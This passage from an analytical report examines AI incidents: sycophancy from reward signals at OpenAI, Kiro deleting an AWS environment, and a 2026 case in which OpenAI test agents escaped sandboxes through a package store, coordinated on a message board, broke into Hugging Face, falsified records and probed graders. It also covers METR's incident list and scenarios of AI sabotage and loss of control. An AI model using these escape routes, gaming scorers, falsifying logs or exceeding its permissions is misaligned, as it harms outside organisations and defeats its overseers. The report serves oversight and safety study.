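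The model's part in the behaviour is also in some doubt. In an apology quoted in Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown*, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Yet on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. The two statements can be reconciled, because the instructions may have set off the behaviour while a differently trained model might have followed them without praising Hitler. xAI could have tested this by giving the instructions to another model, but it has not reported doing so.

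After the incident, xAI deleted the old code and published the new system prompt. Publication helps outsiders only if the published text is everything the model receives, but in July instructions reached Grok through code further upstream. To confirm that the published text is complete, xAI would have to record the full text the running model receives and compare the two.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

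In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, agreed with them too readily, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Developers call this tendency sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal,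 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while two new signals, one of them based on users' ratings, each score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If engineers add either new signal alone, the honest answer still wins by 0.2. If they add both, the flattering answer wins by 0.1, and training will make the model flatter people more. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

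OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results were mostly good, but none of the required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one. These reactions included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new training signal used. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, so the training and the test shared a weakness. OpenAI does not describe this as a common-cause failure, but it acknowledges that the A/B tests lacked the right signals.

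The only warning came from a few expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. Their opinion did not depend on users' ratings, which made it more useful than its vagueness suggested. OpenAI weighed the warning against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it made a change of a few sentences to the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. Removing the behaviour meant withdrawing the whole update, so on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

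OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it gave too little detail about the changes in its release notes. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' opinions. It has not published how much weight it gave each reward signal, or an experiment that removes the signals one at a time, so its explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

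### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three types of chip. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three faults in the surrounding software made some answers worse in August and early September 2025, without any retraining of the models.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests are spread across servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of those who used the company's coding tool during the period had at least one request misrouted.

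A misconfiguration on 25 August caused a different fault. The model occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.

An earlier repair had hidden the third fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the program for choosing the next token sometimes dropped the most likely one, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the program and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying cause. They did not know that the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. Without the workaround, that method sometimes gave completely wrong results.

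Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The reports seemed to contradict one another because the faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different chips. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

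Anthropic attributes the decline to infrastructure alone, so the model weights were presumably the approved ones throughout, and their hash would have matched. Comparing answers from outside would not have helped much at first either, because only 0.8% of requests were affected. A customer who collected 200 answers would have received fewer than two bad ones on average.

The company rolled back the misconfiguration on 2 September and deployed the routing repair on 4 September. A notice quoted by Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, said the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests until 4 September and was resolved. According to the later account, the repair did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, 42 days after the fault began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the running notice on its status page, added another affected model on 12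 September. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live system, which could catch routing errors that pre-release tests would miss.

### The AWS outage and the Kiro agent

An AI agent can also make the change. In December 2025, an AWS service had a temporary outage after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times and Amazon interpret the incident differently.

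The Decoder recounts that the newspaper, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, they also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

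Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters.

Despite their disagreement, both accounts point to excess permissions and a missing second approver. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon told the newspaper the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon is right that these weaknesses do not depend on AI, but the same permissions can be more dangerous when an agent has them, because it can delete a whole environment in seconds, while a person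 may hesitate. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this does not settle how serious each mistake is.

Amazon says Kiro asks for permission by default, but whether it did so before the deletion is not public. The weakness was in human oversight if the engineer approved the deletion without understanding it, or in the tool's settings if the engineer had turned the permission requests off.

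A second incident, which employees said involved Amazon Q Developer, is also disputed. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its later statement, the company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both could be true if something went wrong internally that Amazon does not count as affecting AWS, but the company has not said so.

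### Limits of case reports

In five of the eight cases, people outside the company gave the first warning: users for Grok in February and May and for Claude, and security researchers for Amazon Q and Lilli. This pattern may partly reflect which cases become public, rather than how well companies' own monitoring works, because a company that finds and repairs a problem itself has little reason to publish it.

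Selection also affects which kinds of change become public. Grok's replies about South Africa were conspicuous, but a raised review threshold like Brackwell's would produce no strange output. Suppose 100 conspicuous changes and 100 quiet ones happen in a year, and people discover 90 of the conspicuous ones but only 10 of the quiet ones. Nine-tenths of the known cases would then be conspicuous, even though half of all the changes were quiet. Nobody knows the real numbers, so nobody can tell from published cases how many chains succeeded undetected.

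The case reports also cannot show how many chains failed because a reviewer refused a change or a credential had too little access. AWS has disclosed one near miss. In August 2025, about a month after the Amazon Q incident, the security company Wiz found that several other AWS projects had filters that were too loose about whose changes could start a build. Wiz reported this on 25 August and AWS corrected the filters two days later, according to Techzine's *CodeBreach enables takeover of AWS GitHub repositories*. AWS (2026) checked its logs and concluded that nobody else had exploited the weakness. Calculating how often a given safeguard stops a chain would require many more reports of this kind.

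Most of the details also come from the companies themselves, and their first accounts may be incomplete, as AWS's was in July 2025 and Microsoft's was after the 2023 email intrusion. In the table, "approved" means the people who made the change had the company's permission to make changes of that kind. Times run from the start of the change unless stated otherwise.

| Case | Approved? | First weakness | Missing or failed second check | Means of discovery | Time to reversal |
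|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | No, by xAI's account | One employee could add a line to the prompt | Reviewers missed it | Users read the prompt | Unknown; soon after users complained |
| Grok, May 2025 | No | A route to the live prompt that avoided review | Apparently no comparison with the approved prompt | Users saw odd replies | Less than two days |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | No | A build credential with too much access | No person stopped the release | Report from security researchers | At most six days after release |
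| Lilli, February 2026 | No known change | Parts of the platform required no login | Prompts reportedly in the same writable database | An outside company's test | Access closed two days after the test |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Abandoned instructions left in the code | Review did not catch their return | xAI saw the replies | 16 hours |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Training changes that favoured agreeable answers | No release test for sycophancy; testers' doubts overruled | User feedback and internal signals | About five days |
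| Anthropic, August 2025 | Yes | Faults in routing, configuration and token selection | Tests too insensitive to notice | Users' complaints | 42 days for the routing fault on its own platform |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Yes, but with excess permissions | A misconfigured role | No second approver | Not published | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |

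## Case reports from AI developers' test environments in 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is documented more fully than those eight cases, because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside researchers read about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its AI agents did.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated computers without a direct internet connection. It had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products to measure the models' full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to.

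According to OpenAI's technical report, the two models that took part were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal research model, which was trained to be persistent and never intended for release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

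### Weaknesses in the test environment

Agents in the sandboxes sometimes had to install software. OpenAI therefore gave them access to a package store, an internal server that downloads software packages from the internet and keeps copies. Five weaknesses in or around the store contributed to the agents' access:

- A shared credential. Many research jobs logged in to the store with the same credential, as Brackwell's build jobs do.
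- Permission to write. The agents needed only to fetch packages, but they could also leave material in the store for other agents to find, so they used it as a message board.
- Flaws in the store's software, some of them unknown even to its maker. These let agents gain administrator rights and make the store contact outside websites.
- An indirect network route. The sandboxes could not reach the internet directly, but the store could.
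- Readable signing material. The store signs login credentials to show that they are genuine. After agents had stolen the signing key, a copy stayed in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in.

The second weakness is easy to overlook because it involved no break-in. Wijk and colleagues explain that agents could leave messages in the store with only the permissions needed to install packages, because the store was not designed to keep its users apart. An administrator checking the agents' role for least privilege would have found no permissions to remove.

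On 5 and 6 July, after discovering that agents had administrator rights, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flaw that had given the agents those rights and rebuilt the store. The new store still accepted messages, connected to the internet and had other flaws. The earliest test runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 an agent had reached a public website.

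Every route through the store depended on the store's own internet connection, so cutting or tightly restricting that connection would have blocked them all, including those that used flaws nobody had found. OpenAI later removed the store from this research environment.

Agents stole the signing key on 13 July. On 19 July, agents in a separate run on a different internal model found the leftover signing material and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this, because the store accepted anything signed with the key. Microsoft's outdated key caused the same kind of problem in 2023.

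At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, together with flaws in the company's own systems. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, which set off an automatic build, but the change was never released.

### Signals that OpenAI missed

Oversight channels at OpenAI picked up the agents' activity several times before anyone stopped it.

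| Date | Channel that worked | What people learned | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team's observation | An agent was using the message board, and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | The information did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A network alert | Unusual scanning came from an ExploitGym run that used the store as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
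| 5 July | An alert about an outage | Someone had created an administrator account and altered the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Agents were active well outside their test | Staff began stopping the runs |

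On 12 May, an agent in a training run sent the first message, asking other agents to upload a file that its task needed. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the store.

The alert on 27 June was probably the best opportunity to prevent the break-in. It came a day after agents had gained administrator rights, and the responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff thought the run could continue. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so they likely took the network scanning for a normal part of it. The responders also seem not to have noticed the new administrator accounts, which had existed for only a few hours.

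OpenAI found the administrator-level access nine days after the agents obtained it, and only because the agents had sent the store so much traffic that it stopped working. If they had sent less, the store might have stayed up and nobody would have had a reason to inspect it.

At that point, two groups at OpenAI had already seen the message board but had not stopped the runs. The leaders of the response, who were deciding whether to restart the runs, still did not know what the board was or why it mattered. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had both epistemic access and causal power, but different people held them.

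The type of incident probably also mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue. A security team normally finds out how an intruder got in, closes that route and restores the service. In early July the intruders were the models under test, so restoring the service gave them access again.

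On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the monitoring credentials, but for almost three hours they may have been able to interfere with the kind of monitoring that had detected them.

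The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, which connected the two incidents.

### How a flaw in the environment affected the weights

Rebuilding the store erased the agents' messages, but on 8 July new agents set up another message board using a different method. OpenAI says this happened because the internal model had learned during training to look for such openings.

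OpenAI trained the model in May and June by reinforcement learning. Some training tasks were impossible as set, because a file was missing or a tool did not work. OpenAI did not intend these faults, but says they are hard to avoid in training on this scale. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was using, changed the time and earned the reward.

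Repairing the environment afterwards is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model faced with an impossible task gives up 98% of the time and probes its surroundings for a way round the other 2%. Only probing ever earns a reward. If each round of training multiplies the odds of probing by 1.3, then after 20 rounds the odds are about 190 times as high and the model probes about 80% of the time. Once engineers repair the flaw, neither behaviour earns a reward, so training favours neither and the rate stays near 80%. To bring it down, the developer has to penalise probing or reward the model for reporting that the task is impossible.

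Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found a similar gap in the scoring of the July test, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an article in Fortune. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or tried to cheat and got caught. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. Test marks do not normally change a model's weights, so they could explain learned behaviour only if training used similar scoring. But an agent that reasons about how it will be scored can also respond to the marks directly.

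The main evidence for OpenAI's explanation comes from chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI used AI monitors to search chains of thought from earlier training for misbehaviour. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the communication came from other training in which agents were supposed to work together.

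This evidence has gaps. OpenAI shows that the behaviour became more common during training, but it did not train a second model in a repaired environment for comparison. A persistent model might have discovered the message board in July without any such history. The agent that started the main board did so after it had explored the store for seven hours and concluded that its task was impossible. The internal model's 95% share is also inconclusive, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model.

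In an Anthropic experiment described by Financiarul, the company repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. A habit learned from one set of flawed tasks can therefore carry over to others, though the experiment cannot show how much of OpenAI's incident this explains.

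OpenAI withdrew the internal model instead of relying on the repaired environment. By 23 July it had locked away the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. It then identified another saved version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. To remove a learned behaviour this way, a company needs a record of every copy of the model and every model trained from a copy.

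A configuration setting can also suppress such behaviour. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. They don't change the model's weights, so the behaviour could return if someone altered the prompt. A system prompt used to suppress such behaviour needs at least as much protection as a safety filter.

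### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned two days and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set. The researchers estimate that the final 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. They substantially revised their findings after each return visit, which suggests that two days would have given a misleading picture.

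OpenAI set the period for the outside investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the training in May and June, the events of 19 July, or the company's response and remedies. It therefore did not test OpenAI's account of the missed signals or its explanation of how the model learned to misbehave.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge they were mindful that harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

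Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had AI agents read most of the material. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing without questioning it. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them. Goel and colleagues measured this problem in AI judges, which were more lenient towards models similar to themselves. People checked selected passages but had to trust much of the analysis.

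### Scale of the attack

OpenAI mainly describes the scale of the incident by what the agents reached and left behind. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Wijk and colleagues counted the agents. Of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, over 90% took part in it.

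The message board mattered because an agent no longer had to find a whole chain by itself. Suppose a chain needs three weaknesses and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each one, with all of these chances independent. An isolated agent then has a 1 in a billion chance of finding all three, and the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is about 1 in 830,000. If the agents share what they find, the group needs only one agent to find each weakness. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 finds a particular weakness is about 70%, so the group has about a 34% chance of finding all three.

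The real probabilities are unknown, but the agents did share discoveries in this way. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board, where agents in other runs could use them. OpenAI had relied on the sandboxes to keep agents apart. A risk assessment that considered one agent at a time would have greatly underestimated what they could do together.

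### The agents' motive

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions. Hugging Face also concluded that the intruders wanted answers to a cybersecurity test, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

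To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a flag, a piece of data that serves as proof of a break-in. Many agents had already worked out their flags from public information about the test. But they had also read a paper on ExploitGym, and they wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting those flags.

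OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly reconciles the two explanations. It describes the search for answers online as a main cause of the incident, but says many agents went on attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, because of what they assumed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues' reading therefore fits the later stages better. That reading is also more worrying for oversight, because hiding the answers more carefully would discourage an agent that wants to copy them, but not one that is studying how to deceive the people or programs checking its work.

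Impossible tasks were a major part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If the same share applies to the tasks, at least 269 cannot be solved as intended, yet OpenAI's models have produced correct answers for all but 198. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from unintended methods that OpenAI's scorer did not check for, in which case the test overstated the models' skill at the intended task.

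### Falsified records

OpenAI and the outside researchers agree that agents tried to falsify records of what they had done, mainly to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. A false record still misleads anyone who later relies on it.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had falsified part of the record so that it showed a different action from the one they took. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. The agents' preparations remained visible, and the researchers found no agent that had altered an earlier part of its transcript. They could not exclude more careful falsification, which would be harder to detect.

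Both claims could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate record that the agents did not reach, or if OpenAI counted only serious attempts to deceive a grader and left out tests. Otherwise, OpenAI's statement is wrong for at least those 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with what its graders and monitors received for the same runs. Until then, its statement is weak grounds for trusting the logs.

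A tamper-evident log would help only partly, because these entries were false when they were written. The system that carries out an agent's actions has to record them somewhere the agent cannot access.

The agents made little effort to change their written reasoning, which often described the deception openly. A monitor that read the reasoning would therefore have had a good chance of noticing the deception, even where the record of actions was false.

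Agents also tried to alter the test. They got the package store to save one of their own programs under the name of a trusted test program. OpenAI found no evidence that any run had used the substitute. Its test system would have rejected the substitute if it had identified programs by hash as well as by name.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI is restricting research systems' routes to the internet and is running high-risk code in more strongly isolated sandboxes, so that an agent that takes over one service does not gain a way out. It is also changing its training so that models earn rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. In the invented example above, the training change is the one that would reduce probing.

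OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with access to tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

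If the 30-minute rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the runs about two hours before agents read the stored secrets. On 27 June the responders established that the alert was genuine, so under the rule they should have paused the test. But the rule covers only the most serious alerts, and someone who regards network scanning as normal in a hacking test might not rate an alert about it that highly.

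OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had regained internet access about three days before the break-in, so there was time to act. The monitors OpenAI had at the time were not running on these tests, and extending them to the tests was an obvious improvement.

However, the claim is untested on new cases. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve how its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour, then assessed them on records from the same incident. It also gives no false-alarm rate. Suppose a test launches 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a serious alert for 1 in 1,000. Staff would receive 30 false alarms, which would take 15 hours to dismiss if each took the full 30 minutes. After a few such tests, staff might begin to dismiss alerts too quickly.

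A stronger trial would hide new kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary test runs, without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long it took someone to stop each run. This would also test the human decision, which failed on 27 June even though the alert had worked.

### Findings since the August reports

OpenAI then reviewed its models' wider activity on the internet. On 25 September it announced that it had notified dozens of outside organisations of potentially harmful or unexpected activity, as MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports. During training and tests, models had bypassed access controls and used exposed credentials. They had also used public wiki pages as message boards, so closing the message board in OpenAI's package store had not removed every place where agents could leave messages.

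By mid-November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test environment without enough oversight, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety.

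According to SGGP, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The total depends on what counts as losing control.

### Possible shared causes at other developers

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, other AI companies also reported worrying incidents, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack* (2026). Fortune had counted more than 100 incidents across the industry by mid-October, according to Financiarul's summary. Agents from leading developers had left the environments meant to contain them and attacked outside organisations, including US government websites.

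The appearance of so many reports within a few months is, by itself, weak evidence of a common-cause failure. One company's disclosure gives others a reason to search their old records, so incidents from many months can become public together. Journalists may also count minor cases the same as serious ones.

Two shared causes are plausible. Developers may use the same outside contractor, test or supporting software, so one misconfiguration exposes all of them. Or they may train their models in similar ways, so the models all learn to look for loopholes. OpenAI's review and Anthropic's experiment support the second explanation, because rewarding models for shortcuts seems to have led them to break rules more widely at both companies. Financiarul adds that companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and leave much of the monitoring to other AI models, so people may see scores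 rise without seeing how the models achieved them.

If a shared contractor or test caused the incidents, they should cluster in its environments, affect models with different training histories, and stop once someone corrects the configuration. If similar training caused them, they should appear in unrelated environments and be more frequent in models that were rewarded for exploiting loopholes. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need each company to report who built and configured the test environment, how the agents got out of it, and whether the model's training had rewarded similar behaviour. They would also need the number of runs without an incident, because a contractor that handles most of the industry's tests would be involved in most of the incidents even if its environments were no worse than anyone else's.

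## Outside tests, expert surveys and reporting rules

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies involved, which choose what to publish. Outsiders can add to it by collecting incidents across companies, reviewing a developer's safety argument, attacking a network with its owner's consent, or surveying experts. How much they can learn depends partly on what standards and laws require companies to record and report.

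### METR's collection of incidents

METR, the evaluator whose staff took part in the outside investigation at OpenAI, also ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on the report, the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour has exploitable weaknesses.

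METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list begun for the same report, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and, after a quick review, kept those that looked most interesting. Another 24 come from an AI agent's search of public documents. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

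Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which it describes a new model's tests and risks. Nearly half of all 44 cases are therefore on the list because one company chose to publish them, which is not evidence that its agents misbehave more than others. METR also does not give the number of runs without an incident, so readers cannot calculate an incident rate.

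In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The agent never effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases "if applied". That condition was not met in July, when OpenAI had monitors but was not running them on the test. The list would also be unlikely to include an agent that had successfully erased its traces. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

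METR sorts incidents into four broad severity tiers, and Claude Opus 4.7 then scores each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, and 14 more involve other Claude models. Goel and colleagues found a bias towards similar models, so adding a grader from another company would make the scores more convincing.

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and search the training data, which would let them test explanations like OpenAI's.

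### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developer's intentions. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

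*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this argument. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another. They then drew a model of the system, looked for routes to severe harm, searched every step of the argument for reasons to doubt it, and wrote three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

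Their most important objection is that severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases nobody hid the change, but ordinary controls did not stop it from reaching a powerful system.

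DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold. For financial harm, it was a loss of more than $1 billion from one incident. Only CrowdStrike meets that standard as a counterexample, since Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. That one case is enough to refute a claim that severe harm always requires stealth, and it also supports protecting configuration settings as much as code.

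The reviewers then described three ways in which ordinary mistakes by Google's staff could combine with an agent's normal abilities:

| Setting | Mistakes | Failed control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of an agent | A researcher gives the sandbox a powerful account and unrestricted internet access | Isolation of the sandbox | The agent establishes itself outside the company's oversight |
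| A coding agent | An engineer gives it access to nearly live systems, and a reviewer misses the risk in its new settings | Automated checks and human review | A normal change in traffic sets off a widespread outage |
| A tool that finds security flaws | An engineer in a hurry grants broad access and speeds up the release | Testing of the repair | The repair contains a new flaw, which outsiders exploit |

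Each of these scenarios is a compound failure. In the second, for example, the outage would not happen if the agent could not change the settings or if the reviewer understood what those settings did. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider all three moderately plausible unless Google has extra layers of defence. Stealth and situational awareness would help the agent but are not necessary, so the scenarios could occur even if DeepMind's test results are right.

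Other scenarios take longer. A model helping to write safety software could slightly loosen the scoring in a safety test or add an exception to a log. Nothing would go wrong at first, but months later a more capable successor would face the weakened test. The reviewers rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate, and rising. They think it highly plausible that a company without robust oversight could lose control in a more mundane way, as staff hand over more work to AI and gradually stop understanding the systems they are supposed to check.

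The review, dated 27 April 2026, warned that many copies of a model, each with limited access, might together have close to administrator rights over a whole network if they could communicate through a shared resource. The reviewers did not know whether the copies could do this. Something similar later happened at another company, OpenAI, where an agent sent the first message through the package store on 12 May. One match does not confirm the review's other scenarios, but it suggests that outsiders can recognise a real kind of failure without seeing a company's internal documents.

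A lack of documents still limited the review. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers did not see the threat modelling that the safety case cites. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant Gemini alone or Gemini with its tools, memory and monitors. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or what oversight applied to it. Their scenarios therefore do not show that Google's sandboxes or reviews have these weaknesses.

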